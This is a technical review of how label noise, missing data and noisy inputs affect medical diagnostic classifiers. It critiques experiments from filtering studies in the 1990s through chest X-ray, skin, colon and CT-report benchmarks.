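The patient in the earlier example had a margin of 2 and a typical error of 1, so the answer flipped 2.3% of the time. If 25 irrelevant inputs were added, each with a standard deviation of 1 between patients and each given a weight of 0.2 by chance, they would add 25 × 0.2² = 1 to the variance. The typical error would rise to 1.41, and the answer would flip 7.9% of the time. Four times as many training cases would roughly halve the chance weights and reduce the flip rate to 3.7%.

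Brown, Schneider and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of finite sample size and correlated/noisy input features*, tested neural networks on simulated data drawn from bell curves with known averages and correlations. When the dataset was small, adding noisy or correlated inputs made the networks worse. Statisticians already knew this effect from simpler classifiers. Jain and Raudys (1992), in *On Training Sample Size and Complexity of Artificial Neural Net Classifier*, discuss it as "peaking", in which performance improves as inputs are added and then declines. They describe a similar effect from adding neurons.

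Real case histories contain many such inputs. *Learning from Noisy Medical Data* (Teather, Della Riccia and Teather, 1995) compared five methods for telling multiple sclerosis from disease of the brain's blood vessels in patients referred for a brain scan: neural networks, rule induction, diagnostic trees, Bayes discriminants and logistic models. Their overall performance was very similar, which suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the choice of method did. Because the noise was whatever the records happened to contain, the comparison cannot show how much the noise reduced accuracy. Removing noisy variables beforehand left a smaller set that suited the neural networks and the rule learner better.

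Pechenizkiy and colleagues tried a related remedy against wrong labels, combining the original inputs into fewer new ones before training. The most successful version chose combinations that separated the average patients of each class, which leaves one input when there are two classes. A learner with one input can memorise little about individual patients. With 20% of the labels flipped, this reduced the extra error of naive Bayes by about 20 percentage points on one larynx dataset, but it did not help naive Bayes on four of the eight datasets.

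### Missing measurements

Patients often lack some of the measurements that a network uses as inputs, and the network cannot calculate its weighted sum without a value for each one. *Enhancing the robustness of a feedforward neural network* (1994) describes the common practice at the time of entering zero or another constant and assuming the network would still work.

Suppose the colour count of the 8 mm lesion is missing in the toy melanoma network from earlier. If the program enters zero, the sum falls from 1 to −2 and the score from 0.73 to 0.12, so the network misses the melanoma. If the program enters an average count of two colours, the score is exactly 0.5, which is just enough for the correct answer. The network cannot distinguish a real zero from a missing value unless its designer adds an input that marks missing values.

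*A neural network aid for the early diagnosis of cardiac ischemia* (2002) describes Baxt's later chest-pain network, which used real emergency data with missing values. The network was designed to detect cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, which is a broader category than the heart attacks in Baxt's first studies. It used 40 items from the history, examination, electrocardiogram and first blood tests of 2,204 patients. On average, 5% of all required inputs were missing, as were 41% of the blood markers of heart damage. The network still reached a sensitivity of 88.1% and a specificity of 86.2%, and was more accurate than two existing diagnostic aids and a regression model.

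This is encouraging because the gaps were real, but there was no comparison with complete records, so the effect of the missing data is unknown. Judging from the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 84.8% to 91.4%, roughly 370 of the patients had ischaemia and the network missed about 44 of them. With better blood data, it might have caught some of these. The network may also have learned from which tests were missing, since doctors tend to order a heart test when they already suspect a heart problem. A network that relies on this habit could do worse in a hospital that tests everyone.

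Dropping incomplete records is a poor alternative when the outcome is rare. Ennett, Frize and Walker (2001), who worked on predicting deaths among newborns, point out in *Influence of missing values on artificial neural network performance* that networks already have difficulty finding the factors behind such rare outcomes.

Markey, Tourassi and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of missing data in evaluating artificial neural networks*, isolated the effect of gaps in new patients' data by training a network on complete descriptions of breast lesions from mammograms and testing it on incomplete ones. They used three methods to estimate the missing values. A different type of network, which can work with missing values directly, achieved similar results. The design is useful for safety because a hospital may well train a network on carefully completed research records and then use it on clinical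 records filled in hurriedly.

### A noise test on breast-cell measurements

In *Behavior of Various Machine Learning Models in the Face of Noisy Data*, a student project for a Harvard-MIT course, Blechner (2005) set out to measure how much noise in new patients' data each type of model could tolerate. The data came from 569 breast samples taken with a fine needle, 212 of them cancerous and 357 benign. In an earlier study, Wolberg and colleagues had photographed the cells and used software to outline 10 to 20 nuclei per sample. The software calculated ten properties of each nucleus, including its area, texture and smoothness. For each property, the dataset gives an average, a measure of spread and a "worst" value, which is the mean of the three largest, for a total of 30 inputs.

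Blechner trained neural networks, logistic regression models, fuzzy rules and fuzzy decision trees on the first 380 samples and tested them on the other 189. Fuzzy models allow a measurement to count as partly high and partly low, and Blechner expected this to make them more tolerant of noise. Each type of model had one version with all 30 inputs and one with only three (worst area, worst smoothness and average texture).

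Blechner then made six noisy copies of the test set by adding a random number to every input. The numbers came from a bell curve with a mean of zero. Its standard deviation was 0.001 in the first copy and rose tenfold with each copy, to 100 in the last. The table shows AUCs for the trees, the networks with 20 hidden nodes and logistic regression. It omits the smallest noise level, which had almost no effect.

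| Standard deviation of noise | Tree, 3 inputs | Network, 3 inputs | Logistic, 3 inputs | Tree, 30 inputs | Network, 30 inputs | Logistic, 30 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
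| 100 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The test has a serious flaw because it added noise of the same absolute size to every input, although the inputs have very different scales. At a standard deviation of 1, the three-input tree looks robust, with an AUC of 0.95, while the three-input network is close to guessing.

Smoothness in this dataset runs from about 0.07 to 0.22. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 overwhelms those differences and makes about one value in ten negative, which is physically impossible. Worst area varies far more, averaging 559 in benign samples and 1,422 in cancers, with standard deviations of 164 and 598. If area followed a bell curve in each group, ranking samples by area alone would give an AUC of about 0.92. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 would lower that only to 0.91.

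A model that relies on area can therefore pass the test even when its other inputs are useless. Blechner attributes the tree's good result at the highest noise level to the wide gap in area. A tree splits on one input at a time, so ruined smoothness values probably affected only some of its branches. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of all its inputs. Smoothness needs a weight many thousands of times larger than area's to influence that sum equally, and this weight also magnifies the noise. The three-input networks probably failed for much the same reason.

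The 30-input results are also evidence against the idea that trees are inherently robust. At a standard deviation of 100, the 30-input tree fell to 0.58, below the network's 0.71. At a standard deviation of 1, the 30-input network matched the tree, perhaps because it could rely on several large-valued inputs. Fuzzy logic alone did not protect against noise either, since the three-input fuzzy rules had already dropped to 0.78 at a standard deviation of 0.1. Blechner concluded that the results did not support the original hypothesis, but still thought that the fuzzy trees appeared more resistant and deserved further study. Given the scales of the inputs, even the claim that they appeared more resistant is too strong.

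A fairer test would set the noise for each input as a fraction of that input's normal spread or of its known measurement error. It would also let related errors occur together. Blechner notes that the chemicals used to preserve tissue can change the size of nuclei, which would alter radius, perimeter and area at once. The test instead drew a separate error for each.

Another of Blechner's test sets removed these relationships by replacing every value with a random draw from a bell curve with the average and spread of that input among samples with the same diagnosis. Each input on its own was still as typical of cancer or benign tissue as before, but a nucleus could now have a large area and a small radius. With 30 inputs, the 20-node network's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.74 and that of logistic regression fell from 0.95 to 0.60, while the fuzzy tree's stayed at 0.94. Models that add inputs together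 can have large, opposite weights on two measurements that normally rise and fall together, and the weighted values no longer cancel when the measurements stop moving together.

### Removing suspect labels

Filtering was the first widely studied remedy for label noise that tried to find the wrong labels. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, divide the training cases into four parts. They train several learners on three parts, use each learner to classify the cases in the fourth, and repeat this for each part. A majority filter deletes a case if more than half of the learners' predictions differ from its label, and a consensus filter deletes it only if all of them do.

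A majority filter deletes more correct labels than a consensus filter but keeps fewer wrong ones. Suppose each of three learners independently votes against a correct label 20% of the time. A majority filter then deletes 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, of the correct labels, and a consensus filter deletes only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if each learner also accepts a wrong label 20% of the time, the consensus filter keeps 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the wrong labels, compared with about 10% for the majority filter.

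Brodley and Friedl tested both filters with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier. None of their five datasets was medical. In satellite data on land cover, they swapped labels between easily confused classes until 14% of all labels were wrong. This lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 87.3% to 76.5%. The majority filter raised it to 85.0% and the consensus filter to 82.8%.

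The majority filter deleted 20% of the correct labels and kept 18% of the wrong ones. The consensus filter deleted 7% of the correct labels and kept 42% of the wrong ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier voted against 24% of the correct labels. If all three learners had erred at that rate and independently, the consensus filter would have deleted only 1.4% of the correct labels instead of 7%, so the learners evidently tended to fail on the same cases.

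Doctors and computer scientists in Slovenia and Croatia developed filters to remove noisy cases from medical records. Gamberger, Lavrac and Dzeroski (1996), in *Noise Elimination in Inductive Concept Learning*, applied one to the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases. Each record contained 16 items from the patient's history and one of eight diagnoses, according to *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrač, 1999). The filter is based on the idea that wrong labels make rules longer. A rule such as "stiff joints in the morning mean inflammation" needs an extra clause for every patient who contradicts it, so the filter searches for cases whose removal shortens the set of rules. Later, *Noise detection and elimination in data preprocessing* used the filter to clean data for four learning algorithms, again in medicine.

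The most informative test, reported by Gamberger, Lavrač and Grošelj (1999) in *Experiments with noise filtering in a medical domain*, used the records of 327 patients examined for coronary artery disease. Angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries, served as the reference standard. The researchers trained a rule learner, not a neural network, on nine tenths of the patients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

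| Filter | Average training cases removed, of about 294 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.1% |
| Disagreement with a learner's prediction | 52.6 | 85.6% |
| Shorter rules | 30.2 | 89.0% |
| Shorter rules, confirmed in all 9 repeats | 12.5 | 87.2% |
| Shorter rules, confirmed in at least 8 of 9 repeats | 17.5 | 89.0% |

The best filters reduced the number of errors by about 19 among the 327 patients. Gamberger, Lavrač and Grošelj say that the differences in accuracy between the filters are not statistically significant. The differences in the number of deleted cases are more reliable, and they favour the filters that require repeated confirmation.

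### Rare patients and repeated mistakes

A filter detects disagreement, which may come from a wrong label or from an unusual patient. In the coronary study, the strictest filter picked out 15 of the 327 patients, and the researchers mixed them with five others chosen at random for a medical expert to check. The expert agreed that 14 of the 15 were unusual, but none of the 14 was described as a simple labelling mistake. In 11 of them, the narrowing of the arteries was close to the cut-off between "disease" and "no disease", and the other three had different heart problems, such as a faulty valve.

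Gamberger and colleagues defined noise broadly enough to include such exceptions, and considered it reasonable to remove them when looking for rules for typical patients. Removal is harder to justify for a diagnostic system, because borderline patients and patients with faulty valves will still come to the hospital. A network trained without such patients has no examples of them to learn from.

Brodley and Friedl found an extreme case of this problem in data on bush fires. Each of 3,833 days had a label from 1, for no fire, to 8, for a severe one. Before they had added any noise, the majority filter reduced the training days with a fire from 972 to 49 and removed all nine days in class 7. Measured accuracy still rose, because about 70% of all days had no fire and the classifier now favoured that answer. They suspected that the inputs could not separate the classes or that the original labels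 were too subjective. In medical screening, a filter could likewise delete most examples of a rare disease and still appear to improve the network if accuracy is the only measure.

Filters can also miss mistakes. If a clinic always labels one form of melanoma as a mole, the learners will learn the mistake and vote for the wrong labels. Brodley and Friedl warn that testing on cases labelled in the same way does not expose such errors, since a high score may only mean that the classifier has learned them too. Pechenizkiy and colleagues add that some filters need an estimate of the noise rate in advance, which is rarely available.

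One way to limit the damage is to use a filter only to select cases for review. Brodley and Friedl describe an earlier method by Guyon, Matic and Vapnik that presents unusual cases to a human expert, who decides whether each is an error or an exception. In the coronary study, the expert would have reviewed 15 records instead of all 327. This review would not catch a mistake that everyone in the clinic makes, unless the expert has better evidence than the original label.

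### Small samples and easy data

These experiments could detect only large effects. If a classifier is right for 90% of 189 test patients, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way. In the smallest dataset used by Pechenizkiy and colleagues, each test set had about 25 patients, so one patient changed the accuracy by four points. Repeating the split 30 times makes the average more stable, but it reuses the same 85 people and cannot show how well the method would work for patients from elsewhere. Researchers knew that small samples were a problem. Brown and colleagues found that resampling methods helped to correct the resulting bias, and *The effect of data sampling on the performance evaluation* compared three such methods on diagnostic networks with 1,064 and 206 cases.

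Some of the data were also unusually easy to classify. In Wolberg's study of the breast-cell data, logistic regression on three inputs had already classified 96.2% of the samples correctly. Shifting the decision point affects few patients when the data are this clear-cut, which may be why Clark's networks still classified 98% of the cancer cases correctly when 10% of the training labels were wrong.

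Overall accuracy also does not distinguish missed disease from false alarms, which have very different consequences for patients. Clark does not state which class was mislabelled, so the results could mean more of either.

People had chosen which symptoms to record and which nuclei to outline, so the inputs already depended on human judgement. Experiments with a few hundred patients and at most a few dozen inputs could not show how label noise or blurred photographs would affect a network that takes raw images as input.

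## Experiments that deliberately corrupt training labels

Early experiments found very different effects of label noise on deep networks. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that recognised 91% of handwritten digits even though almost nine in ten of its training labels were wrong. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (Jang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a chest X-ray network got much worse when only 2% of its training labels were wrong.

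Both teams corrupted a known share of the training labels, trained a network on them, and tested it on cases with unaltered labels. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the added errors or from chance. The teams differed in how they added the errors and in how well they could rule out chance.

### Adding wrong labels or replacing correct ones

For every correct label, Rolnick and colleagues added α labels drawn at random from all the classes. With ten digits and α = 100, each picture appears once with its correct label and about 100 times with a random one. About ten of the random labels are correct by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels and each wrong digit gets about 10. A learner that averages over enough examples can still find the correct answer.

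The results were similar for harder pictures. A deep network trained with ten random labels per correct one classified 85% of small everyday pictures correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with many more classes, a network trained with five random labels per correct one had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Simpler networks did worse, and one with a single layer of weights classified only 40% of the digits correctly when trained with 100 random labels per correct one.

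A hospital archive is different because it has a fixed number of patients, so every wrong label replaces a correct one. Under the rule given earlier, *n* cases with a share η of flipped labels are worth *n*(1 − 2η)² correctly labelled ones. A two-diagnosis archive of 10,000 patients with 40% of its labels wrong is therefore worth about 400 correctly labelled patients. If the hospital instead had 10,000 correct labels and added 40,000 patients with random ones, 40% of all labels would again be wrong, but the collection would be worth about 2,000 correctly labelled patients. In general, adding α random labels per correct one divides the value of the correct labels by 1 + α, while replacing correct labels until the noise rate is the same divides it by (1 + α)².

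The digit experiments fit this rule well. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50, a fivefold increase. The rule predicts a 4.6-fold increase (51/11). The noise therefore substantially raised the number of correct labels needed, but the training set was large enough to supply them. Rolnick and colleagues say that correct labels always work better than the same number of noisy ones, and that testing still requires labels checked by experts.

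They also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the correct one. Having ten classes helps because the wrong labels are spread over nine digits. When there are only two diagnoses, every wrong label supports the same wrong answer, so the correct label is no longer the more common one once half the labels are wrong. The noise also never depended on the image itself, so the experiment cannot show what happens when doctors keep misreading one kind of lesion.

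### A chest X-ray network that seemed to fail at 2%

Jang and colleagues doubted that results on tiny pictures of digits would carry over to X-rays. They collected 15,783 chest X-rays from two South Korean hospitals, 7,103 normal and 8,680 showing at least one of five kinds of abnormality. They confirmed each X-ray's label against the patient's CT scan closest in date, and a chest radiologist with more than 20 years of experience re-evaluated each X-ray. They also drew equally large samples from two public American collections, NIH and CheXpert, whose labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports.

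For each collection, they trained one network design to separate normal from abnormal X-rays after flipping 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32% of the training labels. The table shows how far the AUC fell compared with the network trained without flips. A minus sign means it rose. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Training labels flipped | CT-confirmed | NIH | CheXpert | Label-copying classifier |
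|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 | 0.007 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 4% | 0.107 | −0.041 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.224 |

Jang and colleagues found a statistically significant loss in performance from 2% label noise upwards on the CT-confirmed images, but only at 32% on the public collections. They concluded that these networks are extremely sensitive to label noise, and that they appear robust on the public collections only because those collections already contain many wrong labels.

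The losses at low noise rates are too large to be a plausible effect of the flips. Under the sample-cost rule, flipping 2% of the labels does about as much harm as removing 8% of the training images, which would hardly affect a network with some 12,500 images for training and validation. Memorisation could add to the harm, but only to a limited extent. The nearest-neighbour classifier from earlier copies labels and only answers yes or no, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. If its AUC is 0.85 with correct labels, flipping a share η of them lowers it by 2η × 0.35. At 2% noise that is 0.014, a seventh of what the X-ray network lost.

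The printed P values do not resolve this either, because they are inconsistent with the reported drops in AUC. A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the noise had no effect. Jang and colleagues calculated their P values from a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC, which depends on the number of test images. Their CT-confirmed test set had 1,413 normal X-rays and 1,878 abnormal ones. For that set, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.007 at an AUC of 0.85, and about 0.011 for the difference between two networks with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.75. A drop of 0.097 is about nine standard errors, so its P value should be far below 0.001. The paper gives 0.04, which would require a standard error of about 0.047. For CheXpert, it gives a P value of 0.86 for a drop of 0.048 but less than 0.001 for a drop of 0.028, although the larger drop should have the smaller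 P value in test sets of the same size.

Correct P values would be smaller, but they would still account only for chance in which patients are in the test set. Training also involves chance, because the network starts from random weights and sees the images in random order. Jang and colleagues trained each network only once, for 20 epochs (passes through the training images), and they acknowledge that some had not finished improving and that repeated runs are needed. The NIH results suggest how large the variation between training runs can be. Flipping 4% of the labels raised the AUC by 0.041, about three standard errors if that test set was as large as the first, and the wrong labels are very unlikely to have improved the network.

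All six losses on the CT-confirmed images are measured against the same single network trained on unflipped labels. If that network performed unusually well by chance, all six losses are too large by the same amount. The figures fit this explanation, since most of the damage had already appeared at 1% noise, and raising the noise from 1% to 8% added only another 0.038 to the loss, less than the label-copying classifier would lose. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that flipping 16% or 32% of the labels does harm, but weak evidence that flipping 2% does.

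### Were the public labels already wrong?

To check the public labels, Jang and colleagues asked three physicians who were not radiologists to re-read 100 images from each public collection. One radiologist read 200 images from each collection twice.

| Reader | Agreement with NIH labels | Agreement with CheXpert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 75% | 65% |
| Physician 2 | 65% | 77% |
| Physician 3 | 84% | 61% |
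| Radiologist, first reading | 67.5% | 81% |
| Radiologist, second reading | 65% | 77% |

The physicians' disagreement with the labels does not prove that the labels are wrong. In their NIH sample, 75 of the 100 images were labelled "no finding", so someone who called every image normal would have agreed with 75% of the labels. In the CheXpert sample, 85 of the 100 images were labelled abnormal, and someone who called every image abnormal would have agreed with the labels more often than any of the three physicians did. The physicians may have caused many of the disagreements by misreading the images.

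The radiologist's two readings of CheXpert must have agreed with each other on at least 116 of the 200 images, so the reported figure of 112 cannot be right. The first reading differed from the labels on 38 images and the second on 46. With only two possible answers, the readings can differ from each other only where exactly one of them differs from the label, which is at most 84 images (38 + 46).

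Even if many public labels are wrong, that would not explain the flat results, because existing errors don't make a network less sensitive to further ones. If 20% of an archive's labels are already wrong, its value is 36% of a clean archive's. Flipping another 2% multiplies that value by 0.92, the same factor as for a clean archive.

Wrong labels in the test set make a loss of AUC look smaller than it is. With equal numbers of normal and abnormal images, flipping 20% of the test labels shrinks any difference in AUC to 60% of its true size, so a loss of 0.097 would appear as 0.058. Even with 40% of the test labels flipped, it would still appear as a loss of 0.019, whereas the AUC for NIH rose by 0.020 at 2% noise. A simpler explanation is that the network had less accuracy to lose because, as Jang and colleagues report, it never learned the NIH task properly. Chance differences between single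 runs could account for much of the rest.

Most of the studies reviewed by Wei and colleagues found that label noise did substantial harm. Wei and colleagues also object that studies reporting resilience did not check whether handling the noise properly would have improved the results further. But many of the reviewed papers propose a remedy for label noise, which gave the researchers a reason to choose conditions in which the noise was harmful.

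### Memorisation in mammograms

Jang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. When medical images are scarce, researchers often use transfer learning instead, in which a network first learns from a large set of other pictures and then adjusts its weights to the medical task. Richter, Samala and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization error analysis*, tested whether such a network memorises wrong labels. They took a network trained on everyday pictures, retrained it to separate malignant from benign masses in 2,454 breast lesions, and varied the amount of label corruption. The network overfitted by memorising the corrupted data.

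Samala, Chan and colleagues (2020) continued this work in *Generalization error analysis for deep convolutional neural network with transfer learning*. They varied the share of corrupted training data, compared training AUC with test AUC, and measured how far the weights had moved. A large gap between the two AUCs is a sign of memorisation. They concluded that the design of transfer learning must account for how small and noisy the training set is.

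### Corrupting some classes and sparing others

Hospitals usually mislabel some diagnoses more often than others. In *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification*, Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023) asked whether wrong labels for some classes also make a network worse at recognizing a class whose labels are all correct. They expected more harm when the classes look alike. To test this, they used CT images of 11 organs, which a layperson can tell apart, and microscope images of nine types of colon tissue, which look similar to a layperson.

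In each experiment, the researchers left the labels of one class unchanged and gave each image in the other classes a wrong label with a probability between 0 and 100%. The wrong label always came from another of the corrupted classes. They ran each setting at least three times and used a validation set with correct labels to choose the best version of the network.

Accuracy on the corrupted classes fell slowly up to a corruption probability of 80% and then collapsed. This pattern is expected from how often each label appears. In the organ images, a corrupted label could become any of nine others, so the correct label remained the most common as long as the corruption probability was below 90%. In the colon images, it could become any of seven others, so the limit was 87.5%.

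The correctly labelled organs were hardly affected. The network recognised the left lung equally well even when every label for the other organs was wrong. For colon tissue, accuracy on the correctly labelled class varied widely with no clear pattern, and for smooth muscle it rose as the other labels got worse. Khanal and colleagues suggest that noise in the other classes kept the network from overfitting the muscle images. Alternatively, the network may have classified more images as muscle because only the muscle labels followed a pattern. This would raise the measured accuracy, which was the share of muscle images classified correctly and did not count other images misclassified as muscle.

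The design also protected the correctly labelled class, because no image entered or left it. When a clinic mislabels a melanoma as a mole, the melanoma class loses an example and the mole class gains a wrong one. The encouraging organ results therefore don't apply to a network that must separate sick patients from healthy ones.

Networks can also copy a consistent mistake. *Impact of annotation imperfections and auto-curation for deep learning-based organ-at-risk segmentation*, published in December 2024, describes networks that outline an organ to be spared during radiotherapy. The researchers added random errors to some training outlines and errors in a consistent direction to others. Random errors harmed the networks' true performance more when less than half of the outlines were corrupted, while consistent errors harmed it more when over half were. The networks also reproduced the consistent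 errors more closely.

### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Researchers have since developed many methods for training on noisy labels. In December 2025, Ma and colleagues tested ten of them on seven medical image datasets. Three of these methods illustrate the main ideas behind them.

Co-teaching trains two networks together. For each small batch of cases, both networks calculate a penalty for every label. Wrong labels usually have high penalties early in training because they contradict the pattern the networks are learning. Each network therefore selects the cases with the lowest penalties, and the other network trains only on those. If an estimated 20% of the labels are wrong, each network trains on about 102 cases from a batch of 128. The exchange helps because the two networks start from different weights and tend to select different mislabeled cases. The method needs an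 estimate of the noise rate, which hospitals seldom have.

DivideMix does not need the noise rate. It fits two bell curves to the penalties, one for labels that are probably correct and one for labels that are probably wrong. It keeps the images in the second group, which Co-teaching would throw away, but replaces their labels with the networks' own best guesses. Training then continues on both groups, so a confident wrong guess becomes a new wrong label.

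Symmetric cross-entropy keeps every case but changes the penalty. It adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy, −log *s*, in which the network's scores and the label swap places. The second term contains the logarithm of zero, which the method replaces with a fixed negative number. The term then becomes a constant times (1 − *s*), so it is proportional to the mean absolute error described earlier. The usual cross-entropy term keeps the network learning from difficult cases.

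The table shows the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly. Training stopped when accuracy on a noisy validation set was highest, as a hospital without clean labels would have to do. The first two columns use artificial noise that depends on the image. Community health workers labelled the eye photographs and software labelled the chest X-rays, but experts labelled the test images for both.

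| Method | Colon tissue, 50% noise | Skin lesions, 20% noise | Eye photographs, real noise | Chest X-rays, real noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.3 | 80.6 | 59.4 | 34.3 |
| Co-teaching | 89.6 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 35.8 |
| DivideMix | 88.4 | 72.4 | 52.7 | 33.6 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 90.4 | 82.5 | 55.1 | 38.2 |

All three methods helped a great deal on colon tissue, where the classes are similar in size. On the eye photographs, ordinary training beat all ten methods in the benchmark. Every method failed at 90% artificial noise.

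Early stopping accounted for much of the success that might be credited to the methods. With 50% symmetric noise on colon tissue, an ordinary network's accuracy was 52.3% when training ran to the end and 93.0% when it stopped at the best validation score. Co-teaching reached 87.7% with the same stopping rule. On the eye photographs, ordinary training lost 13 percentage points when it continued to the end. These results support Toner's finding that noisy validation labels are often good enough for deciding when to stop, and extend it to medical images. Ma and colleagues rank the methods by their accuracy in the last five rounds, which understates how well ordinary training can do with early stopping.

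### Rare diagnoses that look like mistakes

The methods that select cases by their penalty failed mainly on rare diagnoses. A network learns common diagnoses first, so a correct label for a rare one also has a high penalty early in training. In the skin images, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two of the seven classes early on, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. The eye photographs were divided into five grades of diabetic eye disease. Co-teaching did about as well as ordinary training on the three mildest grades but failed completely on the two most severe, in which patients most urgently need treatment. The filters that Brodley and Friedl tested in 1999 removed most of the rare fire days for the same reason.

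Ma and colleagues checked this explanation by removing colon images until the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. At 20% noise, Co-teaching and a related method, DISC, still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training, but they now did worse than ordinary training on the rare classes. The remaining images were unchanged, so the uneven class sizes must have caused the difference.

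They then modified DISC and DivideMix, mainly by giving each class its own threshold for accepting a label and by changing the penalty. On the eye photographs, this raised the accuracy of DISC from 44.3% to 58.2%, but that only roughly matches ordinary training with early stopping.

Newer methods still have trouble with realistic noise. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits (2026)* describes a network that ends in a quantum circuit favouring smooth responses. With 50% symmetric noise, it classified 89.8% of colon images correctly, compared with 58.0% for the best competing method in the paper. An ordinary network with early stopping scored slightly above 89.8% in the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, although the two set-ups may differ. The paper claims no advantage under noise that depends on the image. Its explanation is that such errors cluster on ambiguous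 images and so form a smooth pattern, which the circuit can learn as easily as the true one.

### Labels that a language model takes from reports

Language models now make it easy to turn written reports into labels, which changes the kind of noise that matters. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) had a language model read radiology reports and mark each finding as present, absent or uncertain. They then trained a network on the CT scans and tested how four kinds of label corruption affected it. One kind flipped labels symmetrically, whatever their category. The others changed all the "uncertain" labels to "absent", to "present", or to a random choice.

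| Training labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.856 |
| All "uncertain" changed to "absent" | 0.828 |
| All "uncertain" changed to "present" | 0.785 |
| All "uncertain" changed at random | 0.770 |
| 40% of labels flipped | 0.529 |
| 100% of labels flipped | 0.135 |

The network in the last row learned very well, despite its low AUC. With every label reversed, it ranked patients in the reverse order, and reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.865. With 40% of labels flipped, the labels are still weakly correlated with the truth, but they contain very little information. If a finding is present in 10% of scans, flipping 40% of the labels leaves only one in seven "present" labels correct. By the earlier variance formula, each case is then worth about 1.5% of a correctly labelled one.

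Changing "uncertain" to "absent" did less harm than changing it to "present", probably because most findings are absent in most scans. Suppose a dataset has 100 correct "present" labels, 900 correct "absent" labels and 100 uncertain cases, half of which have the finding. Adding the uncertain cases to the "absent" group leaves 95% of that group correct, compared with 75% of the "present" group if they are added there instead.

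Li and colleagues conclude that the network tolerates the uncertainty found in real reports better than arbitrary errors. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't hold the amount of noise constant. Flipping 40% of the labels affects both clear and uncertain cases, while the other three tests affect only the uncertain ones. A fair comparison would flip the same number of labels each time.

A radiologist also checked 565 of the language model's labels against the sentences in the reports. Only three labels were "present" where the radiologist judged the finding absent, and most of the other errors were "uncertain" labels where the radiologist saw a clear answer. The training method ignores uncertain labels, so these errors reduce the training data but don't add wrong labels to it. A stronger language model with better instructions avoided many of these errors, and agreement with the radiologist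 rose from 0.546 to 0.844, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The check shows that the labels match the reports, but the reports can still be wrong or follow different conventions. Radiologists in China re-read CT scans from another collection that were labeled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. They considered the hernia worth reporting under local practice in only 33.9% of these scans. A label that is correct in one hospital can therefore count as noise in another.

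### Missed cancers behind a better score

The experiments so far mostly report accuracy or AUC. Pereira and Cordeiro (2026), in *Risk-Aware Robust Learning*, counted missed cancers and false alarms separately. They grouped the skin and colon images into malignant and benign, flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the training labels, and kept the validation and test labels clean. They calculated an average penalty per patient, weighting a missed cancer 20 times as heavily as a false alarm.

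The skin test set had 392 malignant and 1,613 benign lesions. The counts and costs below follow from the paper's sensitivities and specificities, and the last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Training | Labels flipped | Missed cancers | False alarms | AUC | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 114 | 204 | 0.897 | 1.24 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 123 | 373 | 0.798 | 1.41 |
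| Ordinary | 40% | 59 | 910 | 0.688 | 1.04 |
| Co-teaching | 0% | 96 | 248 | 0.891 | 1.08 |
| Co-teaching | 20% | 150 | 231 | 0.843 | 1.61 |
| Co-teaching | 40% | 193 | 334 | 0.734 | 2.09 |
| Call every lesion malignant | – | 0 | 1,613 | 0.500 | 0.80 |

At 20% noise, Co-teaching missed 27 more cancers than ordinary training, but a hospital choosing between the two networks by AUC would have picked Co-teaching because its AUC was clearly higher. At 40% noise, Co-teaching missed almost half of the cancers. Only about a fifth of the training lesions were malignant, so the method may well have discarded many correct "malignant" labels as suspected errors, as it did with rare diagnoses in the benchmark.

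The cost figure can also mislead. Ordinary training appeared safer at 40% noise than with correct labels because the network had begun to call more than half of all lesions malignant. Pereira and Cordeiro warn about this effect and recommend looking at both kinds of error alongside the cost. In the last row of the table, calling every lesion malignant has a lower cost than any of the six trained networks, even though it gives doctors no useful information.

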